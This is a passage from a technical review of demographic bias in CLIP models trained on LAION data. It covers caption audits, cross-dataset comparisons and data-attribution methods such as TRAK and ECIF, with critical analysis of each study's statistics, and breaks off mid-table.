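Girrbach and colleagues used the labels to ask who appears with captions about crime. They retrieved every image whose caption contained at least one of 63 words, such as "thief", "terrorist", "fraud" and "parole", and set aside those with unclear or mixed labels. For each group $g$, they compared its share of these images, $q_g$, with its share of the dataset, $p_g$:

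$$\Delta_g = \frac{q_g}{p_g} - 1.$$

Men's share was 57% above the baseline. The changes by race were:

| Perceived race or ethnicity | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These percentage increases are hard to compare between large and small groups. If men made up half of the baseline, a 57% increase would bring their share to 78.5%, and their share could at most double. A group that made up 2% of the baseline would only have to reach 6.1% for a 206% increase.

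A caption with a crime word such as "arrest" or "prosecution" may accompany a photograph of a police officer or lawyer rather than a criminal. Girrbach and colleagues removed words that did not clearly point to crime, such as "insane", but kept "battery", which can also mean a phone battery. Other captions are sales text, so "gangster" may be the name of a costume. *Models All the Way*, Knowing Machines' investigation of LAION-5B, quotes one sales caption, a product name from a swimwear shop. These differences determine whether a caption is harmful to a reader, but they matter less for CLIP, because training moves the embedding of the whole caption closer to that of the photograph, whether it shows the suspect or the judge.

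The captions also differ in tone. Girrbach and colleagues scored them with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and left out captions that scored zero. Among the rest, 33% of captions for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The average score was 0.06 for men and 0.12 for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions (40%) and the lowest average score (0.03), while White and Southeast Asian people had the highest averages, at about 0.11. Trained sentiment classifiers showed the same pattern.

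News photographs of wars may explain part of the result for Middle Eastern people. Girrbach and colleagues also had a model describe each person, then identified the themes most typical of each group. These included "firearms" and "military" for Middle Eastern men, "basketball" for Black men, and "pregnancy" and "flowers" for White women. The themes need checking by hand, since the Java programming language came up for Southeast Asians, apparently because Java is also the name of an island. The themes also come from generated descriptions, which CLIP never saw in training.

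Errors by the race classifier could have inflated the 206% figure. Its training examples for "Middle Eastern" were photographs whose captions named countries or related terms, and some of these may have been news pictures too. If the classifier learned to associate uniforms or weapons with the label, it would apply the label too often in photographs about crime. The human check used images selected by predicted group and gender, so it cannot show whether errors are more common when the caption contains a crime word.

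A calculation with invented rates shows how large that effect would have to be. Suppose 2% of the people in the dataset are Middle Eastern, and the classifier correctly labels 70% of them but also gives the label to 1% of everyone else. It would then label 2.4% of people as Middle Eastern, and a rise of 206% would take this to 7.3%. If the true share among the crime-word images were still 2%, the classifier would have to mislabel 6% of everyone else there, six times its usual rate. If its error rate stayed at 1%, the true share would be 9.1%, a rise of about 355%, which is larger than the measured rise. Labelling errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they make its size uncertain.

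### Men and anger in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is too large for most groups to label in full, so for *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled 1,004,277 links from the English and multilingual parts of the re-released dataset. They could still download 464,161 of the images. After discarding faces smaller than 48 by 48 pixels, they had 79,902 faces. They used two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, to estimate each person's age, gender and race, and a third, Emo-AffectNet, to classify facial expressions.

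With a sample of this size, random error is at most about half a percentage point for any share, even in the English part alone. The differences between the programs are much larger. FairFace classified 57% to 61% of faces as male, depending on the part of the dataset, while DeepFace classified more than 70% as male. FairFace also classified more faces as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did. Still, both programs classified most faces as male, 50% to 60% as White, and more as aged 20 to 39 than an even spread across ages would give.

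The strongest link between gender and expression was between men and anger. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured it with Ducher's Z. For a group $g$ and an expression $y$ that occur together more often than chance,

$$Z = \frac{p_{gy} - p_g p_y}{\min(p_g, p_y) - p_g p_y},$$

where $p_g$ and $p_y$ are their shares of all faces and $p_{gy}$ is the share with both. $Z$ is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they overlap as much as they can. For men and anger it was 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.43. If men made up 60% of the faces, they would then make up about 77% of the angry ones. Women were overrepresented among happy faces, with a $Z$ of 0.19.

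The narrow interval covers only sampling error. Emo-AffectNet classifies 66.4% of expressions correctly on its own benchmark, and if it is more likely to label men's faces as angry, the association would appear even if men and women in the photographs looked equally angry. Using both FairFace and DeepFace does not guard against this, because the expression labels stay the same. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that their tools may share biases and call for checks against human labels or people's own accounts of their identity.

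Their audit also leaves out the captions. CLIP can learn to match the word "angry" with men only if captions with that word, or related ones, accompany pictures of men. Pictures of angry-looking men with captions about football scores would not directly teach it this association. Connecting the finding to CLIP would also require counting the words in these captions.

### Identity by appearance

A classifier assigned all of these labels based on people's appearance. Girrbach and colleagues stress that they measured perceived gender and race, which may differ from how people identify. They used only two genders because it is rarely possible to tell reliably from a photograph that someone is non-binary, and they acknowledge that this adds to the erasure of non-binary people from AI datasets. They also warn that labelling on this scale can make subjective judgements look like facts. Partly for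 this reason, they share the gender and race labels only on request.

Their main defence is that models have biases about visual cues that people associate with race, so an audit needs to record these cues. That is a good argument when the aim is to trace CLIP's associations, because CLIP's image encoder also has access only to appearance. A photograph of someone who looks to most people like a woman can strengthen the model's link between women and a word, whatever the person's identity. The defence doesn't work for groups without clear visual markers. An association with non-binary people, for instance, would have to come largely through the words in captions, and counts based on appearance would miss it.

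The labelling models have biases of their own. Girrbach and colleagues built their classifiers by further training SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP that also learned from image-text pairs. They respond to concerns about bias by noting that the three voting models had different language models and training data, and that people checked the results. Voting removes mistakes that only one model makes, but not stereotypes that all three share. Catching those depends mostly on the human check, and the people checking often disagreed about race.

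### From counts to what a model learns

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues caution that imbalances in a dataset "do not map straightforwardly to model bias". An audit for offensive material would miss ordinary captions like those in the nurse and doctor example. Counting words by group would reveal the stereotype, but because no single pair is harmful, there would be no obvious list of pairs to remove.

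The crime counts also differ from what Agarwal and colleagues found when they had OpenAI's CLIP label faces. Girrbach and colleagues write that their counts confirm those earlier findings, which is true for men. But White people appear with crime words less often than expected in LAION-400M, while CLIP gave crime-related labels to White faces more often than to those of any other group. Middle Eastern people had by far the largest rise in crime words in the captions, but their faces ranked third in CLIP's labeling. OpenAI trained its model on different data, and competition between the labels affected the rates, so the mismatch does not show that caption counts are irrelevant. A fair comparison needs a model trained on LAION-400M and a measure that does not depend on which other labels are available.

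## Whether dataset statistics predict the encoder's bias

Researchers have tested whether the counts from dataset audits predict what a model learns by comparing models trained on different datasets and by comparing thousands of words within a single dataset.

### From 400 million pairs to 2 billion

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, examined whether the larger LAION-2B-en dataset has more hateful text than LAION-400M and whether models trained on it are more biased. They randomly sampled 12.8 million captions from LAION-2B-en and 3.2 million from LAION-400M. They scored each caption with Pysentimiento, which estimates the probability that a text is hateful, aggressive or targeted at someone. In LAION-400M, 0.298% of sampled captions scored above 0.5 on at least one of these measures, compared with 0.344% in LAION-2B-en.

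The 95% confidence intervals, 0.292–0.304% and 0.341–0.347%, don't overlap, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference. But the rate rose by only 15%. The researchers mention LAION's lower similarity threshold for the larger dataset as a possible cause. The number of such captions grew much more, from roughly 1.2 million to 8 million, because the larger dataset is more than five times the size of the smaller one.

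They then compared two OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 models, one trained on each dataset. The test images were 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender and posed in identical grey T-shirts with neutral expressions. The models classified each portrait under one of eight labels: "human being" and the seven non-human and crime-related labels that Agarwal and colleagues had used.

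| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Mean "criminal" score, Black men | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Mean "criminal" score, Black women | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Black men with "criminal" as top label | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| Black women with "criminal" as top label | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| All faces with "human being" as top label | 18.6% | 9.4% |

These large changes in what a user would see may come from a small change in the embeddings. The scores are probabilities computed after multiplying each cosine similarity by 100. For a single photograph, the "criminal" score goes from 0.22 to 0.65 if that label's similarity rises by 0.019 and the others stay the same. The LAION-2B-en model also trained for longer, on about 32 billion examples counting repeats, compared with about 13 billion (32 passes over the data) for the LAION-400M model. The comparison cannot separate the effect of hateful captions from the effects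 of a larger dataset, a looser filter and longer training.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, extended the test to 14 OpenCLIP models, though only three architectures came in versions trained on both datasets. With ViT-L/14, the larger dataset raised the probability of labelling Black men "criminal" by 65% and Latino men by 69%. With the smaller ViT-B models, it lowered these probabilities by 20% and 47%. (The figures are probably percentage points, since a rise from 14.0% to 77.4% is more than fivefold.)

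The architecture mattered at least as much as the dataset. Among models trained on LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 labelled 14% of the Black men "criminal" and ViT-B/32 labelled nearly all of them. No count of captions could have predicted both rates, because the training pairs were the same. The researchers acknowledge that other labels, prompt templates or models could reverse their results, but they still attribute the harm they measured to dataset scaling. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested only one large architecture and the two smaller ones moved the opposite way.

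The order of the groups was more stable than the rates. All the models gave the "criminal" label higher probabilities for Black and Latino faces than for White and Asian ones. For ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, the rates were 66% for Black faces, 52% for Latino, 37% for White and 24% for Asian. This resembles the order in the crime-word counts for the same dataset, in which White and East Asian people tied for last. The match is closer than for OpenAI's model, and no race labels competed with "criminal" in this test. Still, four groups would fall into such an order by chance about one time in twelve. The match is also less certain because the database has a single "Asian" category, and crime words appear more often than expected with Southeast Asian people.

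### Size, source and filtering

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared OpenAI's models with OpenCLIP models, using two encoder sizes and both LAION datasets. They tested them on FairFace and on PATA, a collection of photographs of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. Their measure of skew is the relative gap between two groups' label rates:

$$S = \frac{p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}}}{p_{\text{low}}}.$$

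If one group receives a label 12% of the time and another 8%, $S$ is 0.5. For race, $S$ is the average over all pairs of groups.

They conclude that the larger LAION dataset made every measure of bias worse, but their main results table is more mixed. For crime labels, skew rose in six of eight comparisons and fell in two.

The source of the data made a larger difference. On FairFace, with ViT-L/14 models trained on about 400 million pairs each, the gender skew in crime labels was 0.23 for OpenAI's data and 2.18 for LAION's, while the race skew was 5.28 and 2.76. (In their abstract, Al Sahili and colleagues describe the reverse, with LAION better on gender and worse on race.) But OpenAI's model gave crime labels to 13% of all faces and the LAION model to only 3%. If there were as many men as women, the rates for the two genders would be about 11.7% and 14.3% with OpenAI's data, and 1.4% and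 4.6% with LAION's, a gap of about 3 percentage points in both cases. LAION's gender skew is almost ten times as large mainly because its model used the labels less often.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) also found that the choice of dataset matters, in a much larger comparison that ran 26 tests on 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Each test compares two sets of things, such as men and women or flowers and insects, by how much closer they lie to pleasant words or images than to unpleasant ones. The effect size is the difference between the two sets' averages, measured in standard deviations, as with $d(c)$. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts effect size from dataset family, architecture, number of parameters and number of training pairs.

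Only the dataset family was a significant predictor. Compared with models trained on CC12M (12 million pairs), effect sizes were 0.333 higher for LAION models, 0.351 higher for OpenAI's models and 0.608 higher for models trained on DFN, a dataset filtered by a neural network trained to pick useful pairs. Ghate and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering for performance increases social bias.

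The regression alone can't support that conclusion. Eight of the 26 tests concern flowers and insects or musical instruments and weapons, and models that do better on ordinary image tasks tend to have larger effects in these tests. A dataset that produces better models could therefore have a higher coefficient without producing stronger social stereotypes. The dataset also enters the regression only as a name, so the result doesn't show which of the dataset's contents matter.

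Girrbach and colleagues ran their gender and race classifiers on CC12M and found a mix of people much like that of LAION-400M, with somewhat more White people. This mix is therefore unlikely to explain the lower effect sizes. CC12M is also small, and its creators replaced people's names with a placeholder and removed offensive pairs. Any of these factors could have weakened associations.

Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of dataset size, but this may depend on the bias they measured. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) examines the traits that CLIP models associate with faces and finds that dataset size predicts how closely the structure of these associations resembles that of human first impressions. A model trained on a larger dataset could reproduce subtle human biases more faithfully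 without any change in the average strength of cruder ones.

### Comparing words within one dataset

Comparing words avoids many of these difficulties, because every word comes from the same dataset and training run. Girrbach and colleagues took a list of 3,488 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and added the words from So-B-IT. They kept words that are in WordNet, a dictionary database, and occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M's captions. This left 2,261 words from the main list and 356 from So-B-IT.

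For each word, they retrieved the captions that contain it and kept those whose images show only men or only women, according to automatic labels. The data bias is the share of these images that show women. If 300 of the images for "sailor" showed men and 100 showed women, the data bias would be 0.25. The model bias is $d(c)$, the standardised difference between the word's similarity to images of women and its similarity to images of men. They then fitted a straight line to predict model bias from data bias.

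The minimum of 100 occurrences excludes words whose share would be mostly noise. With 100 usable images and a true share of one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points. But the minimum also counts images that are later discarded because they show no people or both genders, so a word that barely passes could have only 20 usable images and a standard error of 11 points. This noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is.

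$R^2$ measures how well the line fits. With $d_c$ as the measured bias of word $c$, $\hat{d}_c$ as the line's prediction and $\bar{d}$ as the average over all words,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (d_c - \hat{d}_c)^2}{\sum_c (d_c - \bar{d})^2}.$$

For a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M, it was between 0.57 and 0.71 depending on the images used to measure $d(c)$, and the same pattern held across 12 CLIP models. This is the best evidence so far that the frequency of ordinary captions predicts a bias in CLIP. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions with these words accompany images of people who are not White, so there is no comparable estimate for associations such as the one between Black men and crime.

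### What "60–70% of gender bias" means

This $R^2$ of 60–70% measures how well the caption statistics explain differences in bias between words. It is high if the words most associated with women in the captions are also the words closest to women in the model, whatever the overall level of bias. We therefore can't conclude from it that removing or rebalancing the captions would remove 60–70% of the bias.

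Five words with invented values show the difference. A negative $d$ means that the word lies closer to men.

| Word | Share of images showing women | Model bias $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| plumber | 0.10 | −1.35 |
| pilot | 0.30 | −1.05 |
| singer | 0.50 | −0.65 |
| teacher | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| nurse | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The best-fitting line through these points is $\hat{d} = -0.60 + 1.975\,(x - 0.5)$, where $x$ is the share of women, and $R^2$ is 0.99. If this line described cause and effect exactly, rebalancing the captions until every word had a share of 0.50 would give each word a bias of −0.60, which still leans towards men. Almost all of the differences between words would disappear, but the average absolute bias would fall by 9%, from 0.66 to 0.60.

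Girrbach and colleagues found a real lean, though smaller than in this example. Words that occur about equally often with men and women in LAION-400M tend to lie closer to men in CLIP. The 60–70% figure does not measure this shared lean, because adding the same amount to every word's bias leaves $R^2$ unchanged.

$R^2$ also describes the fit across the whole list of words, so the prediction for a particular word can still be far off. With an $R^2$ of 0.64, the typical prediction error is still 60% of the standard deviation of bias across words. The fit was much worse when Girrbach and colleagues tested two smaller sets, 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, using a slightly different measure of data bias. Nearly all the crime words leaned towards men in both the captions and the model, but how far a word leaned in the captions poorly predicted how far it leaned in the model. They attribute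 the poor fit to the small number of words, but a small sample makes a correlation imprecise rather than low. The narrow range of bias among the crime words may matter more, since it leaves less variation to predict.

### What the counts leave unexplained

Some of the unexplained 30–40% of the variance comes from the measurement, because $R^2$ changed with the probe images even though the captions and the model stayed the same. It was highest for LAION-400M's own images, which the model had seen in training. Noise in the gender shares of rare words also contributes.

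A word can also acquire a bias indirectly. Suppose "foreman" rarely appears with a picture of a person but often appears in captions with "construction", and "construction" often accompanies pictures of men. CLIP could then place "foreman" close to men even though few images captioned "foreman" show men. Girrbach and colleagues consider such indirect co-occurrence the most promising way to improve the prediction, but they have not tested it. Replacing the linear fit with a cubic one raised $R^2$ by only one to three percentage points, mostly by better predicting the words most strongly associated with men, whose model bias grows faster than a linear fit allows.

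Girrbach and colleagues also suggest that the model may amplify biases in the data. Amplifying the bias of some words more than others would lower $R^2$. But if training doubled the bias of every word, the line would be twice as steep and fit exactly as well, so the variance it explains can include amplification. We can't detect amplification from the slope either, because the two axes have different units (a share of images and a standardised difference in similarity).

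Some of the explained variation may come from proxies such as clothes and settings rather than from a direct link between word and gender. Proxies can't account for all of it, though, because the fit still explained 57% of the variation when the probe images showed only faces. The automatic gender labels could also raise the correlation if the classifier and CLIP make the same mistakes, but the classifier did too well in the human check for this effect to be large.

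The same LAION-400M counts also predicted the gender bias of two versions of Stable Diffusion trained on subsets of LAION-5B, with $R^2$ values of 0.64 and 0.63. Counts from one web dataset can therefore predict the bias of a model trained on another, presumably because both datasets reflect the same habits in how people caption pictures of men and women. We would expect a good fit if the captions caused the bias, but the fit does not identify which image-text pairs are responsible.

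## Scoring individual image-text pairs by their influence

Researchers use data attribution methods to find the image-text pairs from which a model learned an association. These methods score each training pair by its estimated effect on one output, such as how well the model matches a certain photograph to a certain caption. Most are additive, meaning that the estimated effect of removing several pairs is the sum of their scores.

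### Similar pairs and influential pairs

The simplest way to find candidate pairs is similarity search. A researcher embeds every training pair once, then sorts the pairs by how close they are to the target. Park and colleagues used this as a baseline for their method, TRAK, and averaged two cosine similarities, one between the images and one between the captions. The search needs no gradients or retraining, but it assumes that the model learned the target from the pairs most similar to it.

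Park and colleagues found that this assumption failed for a language model they had fine-tuned on short texts about known facts. They removed different sets of these texts, trained again, and measured the model's accuracy on 50 of the facts. Removing the texts with the highest TRAK scores lowered accuracy by 34%, compared with 12% for removing the texts that stated the facts and 10% for removing the closest keyword matches. The model may have combined several texts or learned from the form of a sentence. For example, "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" can help it answer that someone from Korea is Korean. Likewise, the photographs of women captioned "nurse" that look most like a target may not be the ones from which CLIP learned the association.

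### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example from the slope and curvature of the loss. In an ordinary loss, each training example $i$ has a term of its own, $\ell_i(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training finds the weights $\theta^\star$ that minimise the sum of these terms, so the gradients cancel there:

$$\sum_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta^\star) = 0.$$

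Now give example $m$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, which adds $\varepsilon\,\ell_m$ to the loss, and call the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$. The gradient of the new loss must be zero at $\theta_\varepsilon$. Expanding it around $\theta^\star$ and keeping only first-order terms gives

$$H(\theta_\varepsilon - \theta^\star) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_m(\theta^\star) \approx 0,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss. Setting $\varepsilon = -1$ cancels the example's term, which is the same as removing the example. The weights then move by

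$$\theta_{-m} - \theta^\star \approx +H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m(\theta^\star).$$

The sign is positive because training moves the weights against an example's gradient, and removal undoes this. An output $f$ changes by

$$\Delta f_m \approx \nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m(\theta^\star).$$

If $f$ is the similarity between "nurse" and a photograph of a woman, a negative $\Delta f_m$ means that removing pair $m$ would weaken the association.

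A model with a single weight shows how good the estimate is. Let the data be 1, 2 and 6, and let each example's loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x_i)^2$, so that the best $\theta$ is the average, 3. The Hessian of the summed loss is 3, and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing this example moves $\theta$ by −3/3 = −1, to 2. The correct value is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change because it uses the curvature from before the removal. With millions of examples, each one contributes so little curvature that this error is usually negligible.

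Published influence scores don't all use the same sign. Park and colleagues define TRAK scores as the output with the example minus the output without it, so a high score means the pair raises the output. They also describe their influence function formula as the effect of giving an example more weight, but the formula lacks the minus sign this requires, so it gives the effect of removing the example, apart from scale. A researcher who confuses the two conventions will remove the pairs that weaken an association instead of those that strengthen it.

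Deep networks also violate the derivation's assumptions. Training usually stops before an exact minimum, and the loss has many minima, so a retrained model can end up near a different one. Park and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, with reference scores that require training tens of thousands of models on random subsets of the data. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.03 for influence functions and 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models.

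The Hessian is also too large to compute in full in practice. For a model with 100 million weights, it has 10 quadrillion entries. TracIn, another attribution method, doesn't use the Hessian. At several checkpoints saved during training, it multiplies the gradient of a training example's loss by the gradient of the target's loss, then adds up the products. Its correlation with the CIFAR-10 reference was 0.00.

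### A pair in other pairs' loss terms

A more basic assumption, that cancelling an example's own loss term removes the example, fails for CLIP because each pair also serves as a wrong answer for the other pairs in its batch. In the batch with the nurse, doctor and bicycle pairs, two terms push the nurse caption away from the photo of the man. The nurse pair's loss pushes with a force of 0.359 because it trains the model to match the nurse caption to its own photo over his. The doctor pair's loss pushes with a force of 0.406 because it trains the model to match his photo to its own caption over the nurse caption.

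An ordinary influence function for the doctor pair would account for only the 0.406, because the remaining 0.359 comes from the nurse pair's loss. Deleting the doctor pair from the batch would remove both, so the estimate misses 47% of the pressure the doctor pair puts on this similarity.

### TRAK for CLIP

TRAK replaces the network with logistic regression, a simple model for which statisticians have long had a good estimate of one example's effect. To apply it to CLIP, Park and colleagues treat a pair as two classification problems. Let $p$ be the probability of picking the right image for the caption, and $q$ the probability of picking the right caption for the image. The output is the sum of the log-odds:

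$$f = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

For the nurse pair, $p$ is 0.592 and $q$ is 0.578, which gives an $f$ of 0.69. Without the doctor pair in the batch, $f$ would be 5.3 for the same model and the same nurse pair. A researcher therefore has to fix the comparison pairs before computing any scores, just as label rates need a fixed list of labels. In terms of similarities, the first part of $f$ for caption $i$ is

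$$-\log \sum_{j \neq i} e^{S_{ij} - S_{ii}}.$$

Park and colleagues print this sum with $j = i$ included, which gives $\log p$ instead of the log-odds.

The log-odds $f$ are useful because a single matching problem has the loss $\log(1 + e^{-f})$, exactly as in logistic regression. This equality fails when two problems are added together. The nurse pair's loss is 1.07, but the formula gives 0.41 when applied to the summed $f$. Logistic regression is therefore an approximation for CLIP even before the network is simplified.

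The next step is to treat the network as linear near its trained weights:

$$f(z;\theta) \approx f(z;\theta^\star) + \nabla f(z;\theta^\star)^\top(\theta - \theta^\star).$$

Each pair $z$ now enters the model only through its gradient, which has one entry per weight. TRAK shrinks this gradient by random projection, multiplying it by a matrix $P$ of random numbers with $k$ columns to give $\phi_i = P^\top \nabla f(z_i;\theta^\star)$ for pair $i$. With $k$ = 4,000, a size Park and colleagues used in some of their tests, a gradient of 100 million numbers is reduced to 4,000. Apart from a common scale, the projection keeps the dot products between gradients nearly the same, and the logistic regression depends almost entirely on those dot products.

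The score comes from the one-step Newton formula, which estimates the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. In TRAK's simplified version, the score of training pair $i$ for target $t$ is

$$\tau_i = \phi_t^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i\,(1 - p_i),$$

where $\Phi$ holds the projected gradients of all training pairs and $p_i$ is the model's probability of matching pair $i$ correctly. A pair scores high if its gradient points the same way as the target's and the model still finds it hard to match. The full formula has a denominator that corrects for the example's own curvature. In the example with the average, it would turn the estimate of 2 into the exact 1.5. Park and colleagues dropped the denominator, along with a matrix of weights, because neither made much difference in their experiments.

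The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian and splits the score among similar pairs. If 100 pairs have the same gradient and no other pair has a component in that direction, each gets a hundredth of the score that one such pair would get alone. A stereotype learned from a hundred thousand ordinary captions would therefore produce many tiny scores.

TRAK reduces noise in two more steps. It first averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to smooth out differences between training runs. Saved checkpoints from a few training runs can replace many separate models with little loss of accuracy. TRAK then applies soft-thresholding, which sets scores close to zero to exactly zero and moves all others towards zero by the same amount. This step is based on earlier evidence that a prediction depends on only a few training examples. That may not hold for a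 stereotype spread over many captions, and soft-thresholding could then remove the scores a tracing study needs.

### Removing 400 pairs from MS COCO

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on small CLIP models trained on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They took 100 image-caption pairs from the validation set as targets. For each target, they removed the training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, trained ten new models from scratch, and measured how far the cosine similarity between the target image and its caption fell.

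Removing the 400 highest-scoring pairs, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space lowered it by 0.11, and removing 400 pairs chosen by TracIn had no significant effect.

The rankings also differed in content. For one target, the nearest neighbour was a picture of a polar bear, but its TRAK score was negative, which implies that removing it would improve the match. Another target showed giraffes that its caption did not mention. Similarity search returned pictures of giraffes, while the pairs with the highest TRAK scores had the phrase "a couple of animals" in their captions, and some showed no giraffes.

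This is good evidence that attribution can find pairs that matter to a CLIP model. The removals changed the retrained models, and TracIn's result is a rough control because it shows that losing 400 pairs does not by itself weaken a match. TRAK leaves out a pair's role as a wrong answer for other pairs, so the results also suggest that a pair's own loss terms account for much of its effect on a single match.

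However, MS COCO is very different from web-scraped data. A few hundred of its pairs may provide most of what a model can learn about one kind of scene, whereas LAION has millions of pairs on common subjects. The test also took a lot of computation even at this size, since 100 targets with ten runs each required 1,000 training runs per method for one removal size.

### ECIF and the role of wrong answers

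*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (Xie, Ren and colleagues, ICLR 2026; preprint 2024) proposes the Extended Influence Function for Contrastive Loss (ECIF), which accounts for both roles. Its positive term, $\mathrm{Pos}_n$, consists of pair $n$'s own two matching losses, and the ordinary derivation applies to it.

The negative term needs a way to remove a pair gradually from the other pairs' losses. Xie and colleagues add $\log \zeta$ to the similarities between pair $n$ and the rest of the batch, which multiplies their exponentials by $\zeta$. At $\zeta = 1$ nothing has changed, and as $\zeta$ approaches 0 the pair stops being a wrong answer. The loss for matching another caption $k$ to its image becomes

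$$\ell_k(\zeta) = -S_{kk} + \log\Big(\sum_{j \neq n} e^{S_{kj}} + \zeta\, e^{S_{kn}}\Big).$$

Differentiating with respect to $\zeta$ at $\zeta = 1$ gives

$$\frac{d\ell_k}{d\zeta}\bigg|_{\zeta=1} = \frac{e^{S_{kn}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{kj}}} = p_{kn},$$

which is the probability of wrongly matching caption $k$ to image $n$. Moving $\zeta$ from 1 to 0 therefore lowers this loss by about $p_{kn}$. Writing $q_{kn}$ for the probability of wrongly matching image $k$ to caption $n$, the first-order negative term is

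$$\mathrm{Neg}_n = \sum_{k \neq n} (p_{kn} + q_{kn}).$$

For the doctor pair, the four probabilities are 0.359 and 0.387 for the nurse caption and photo, and 0.050 and 0.054 for the bicycle caption and photo. Their sum, 0.85, approximates the total reduction in loss. The exact reduction in each loss is $-\log(1 - p)$, which gives a total of 1.04. The approximation is good for wrong matches to which the model assigns a low probability, but it underestimates the reduction for confusing ones like the nurse and the doctor.

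With the sign convention used for the ordinary influence function, the weights after removing pair $n$ are estimated by

$$\theta_{-n} - \theta^\star \approx +H^{-1}\big(\nabla \mathrm{Pos}_n + \nabla \mathrm{Neg}_n\big).$$

Xie and colleagues write both parts with a minus sign because they define them as the effect of giving a pair more weight. To remove a set of pairs, they add up the estimates for those pairs and adjust the model's parameters without retraining.

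A summary of *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* on the Paper Notes website inverts the ratio in the negative term, giving it as $1/p_{kn}$, and the January 2025 preprint appears to do the same. The conference slides omit the term. The inverted ratio can't be the derivative. For the doctor pair, it would be 2.8 for the nurse caption and 20 for the bicycle caption, so the least confusing wrong match would count most. Its gradient would also point the wrong way, because $1/p$ falls as $p$ rises. This may be a misprint that isn't in the researchers' code, but a correct implementation of ECIF needs the probability itself.

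ECIF also requires a record of which pairs shared a batch. If the training program reshuffles the data on each pass, a pair is compared with different mismatched images and captions each time, so its negative term changes. The theoretical bound on ECIF's error holds only for convex losses, and CLIP's loss is not convex.

### How well ECIF matches retraining

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on small labelled datasets, removed some of the examples, and compared ECIF's updated model with one they had actually retrained. These are the accuracies and running times that the slides and the Paper Notes summary give:

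| Dataset | Accuracy, retrained | Accuracy, ECIF | Time, retrained | Time, ECIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 (dishes) | 84.93% | 84.87% | 875 s | 437 s |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 73.50% | 73.00% | 754 s | 444 s |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 68.16% | 68.53% | 995 s | 437 s |
| FGVC-Aircraft (aeroplanes) | 23.07% | 22.77% | 1,174 s | 456 s |

ECIF saved 41% to 61% of the time needed for retraining, somewhat less than the 50–80% claimed in the slides. Its accuracy was within half a percentage point of retraining on all four datasets, but two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. The model before any removal was also only about 0.5 to 1.2 points less accurate than the retrained one, so even a poor estimate could come close to the retrained model's accuracy. Comparing the two models' outputs image by image would be a stricter test.

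Another test removed the 10% of examples that each method ranked as most harmful. On Food101, accuracy rose from 83.9% to 84.9% with ECIF but fell to 77–78% with TRAK, TracIn and a version of the ordinary influence function. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 72.3% to 73.0% with ECIF and fell to 59–62% with the others. The summary says the older methods did worse because they don't account for a pair's two roles.

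A method that fails to find harmful examples should do about as badly as random choice, though, and removing a random tenth of the data would hardly lower performance by 10 points or more. The older methods seem to have found very helpful examples instead. A reversed sign would produce this pattern, since high TRAK scores mark helpful examples. The published figures don't show whether that happened, so they are weak evidence that ECIF ranks pairs better than TRAK.

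Xie and colleagues tested whether ECIF could find mismatched labels by shuffling 10% to 30% of the labels in a dataset and scoring the examples by how much their removal would lower the loss on clean validation data. Eight of the ten top-ranked examples had shuffled labels, compared with one to three expected by chance. But finding mismatches is a different task from finding the source of a stereotype. A photograph of a female nurse captioned "nurse" matches its caption, so a search for mismatched pairs should miss it.

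Xie and colleagues' method for tracing a wrong prediction is closer to what a bias study needs. Some training examples have a large effect on the weights in general and so rank high for almost any target. To avoid returning these, they limit how far the weights may move and look for the examples that most change the target's loss within that limit. The examples they found looked similar to the misclassified images in shape or texture. This makes the results plausible, but retraining without those examples would be a stronger test.

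### Cost, assumptions and evidence

The four methods differ most in how much of the training process they represent:

| Method | Main cost | Main assumption | Evidence on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
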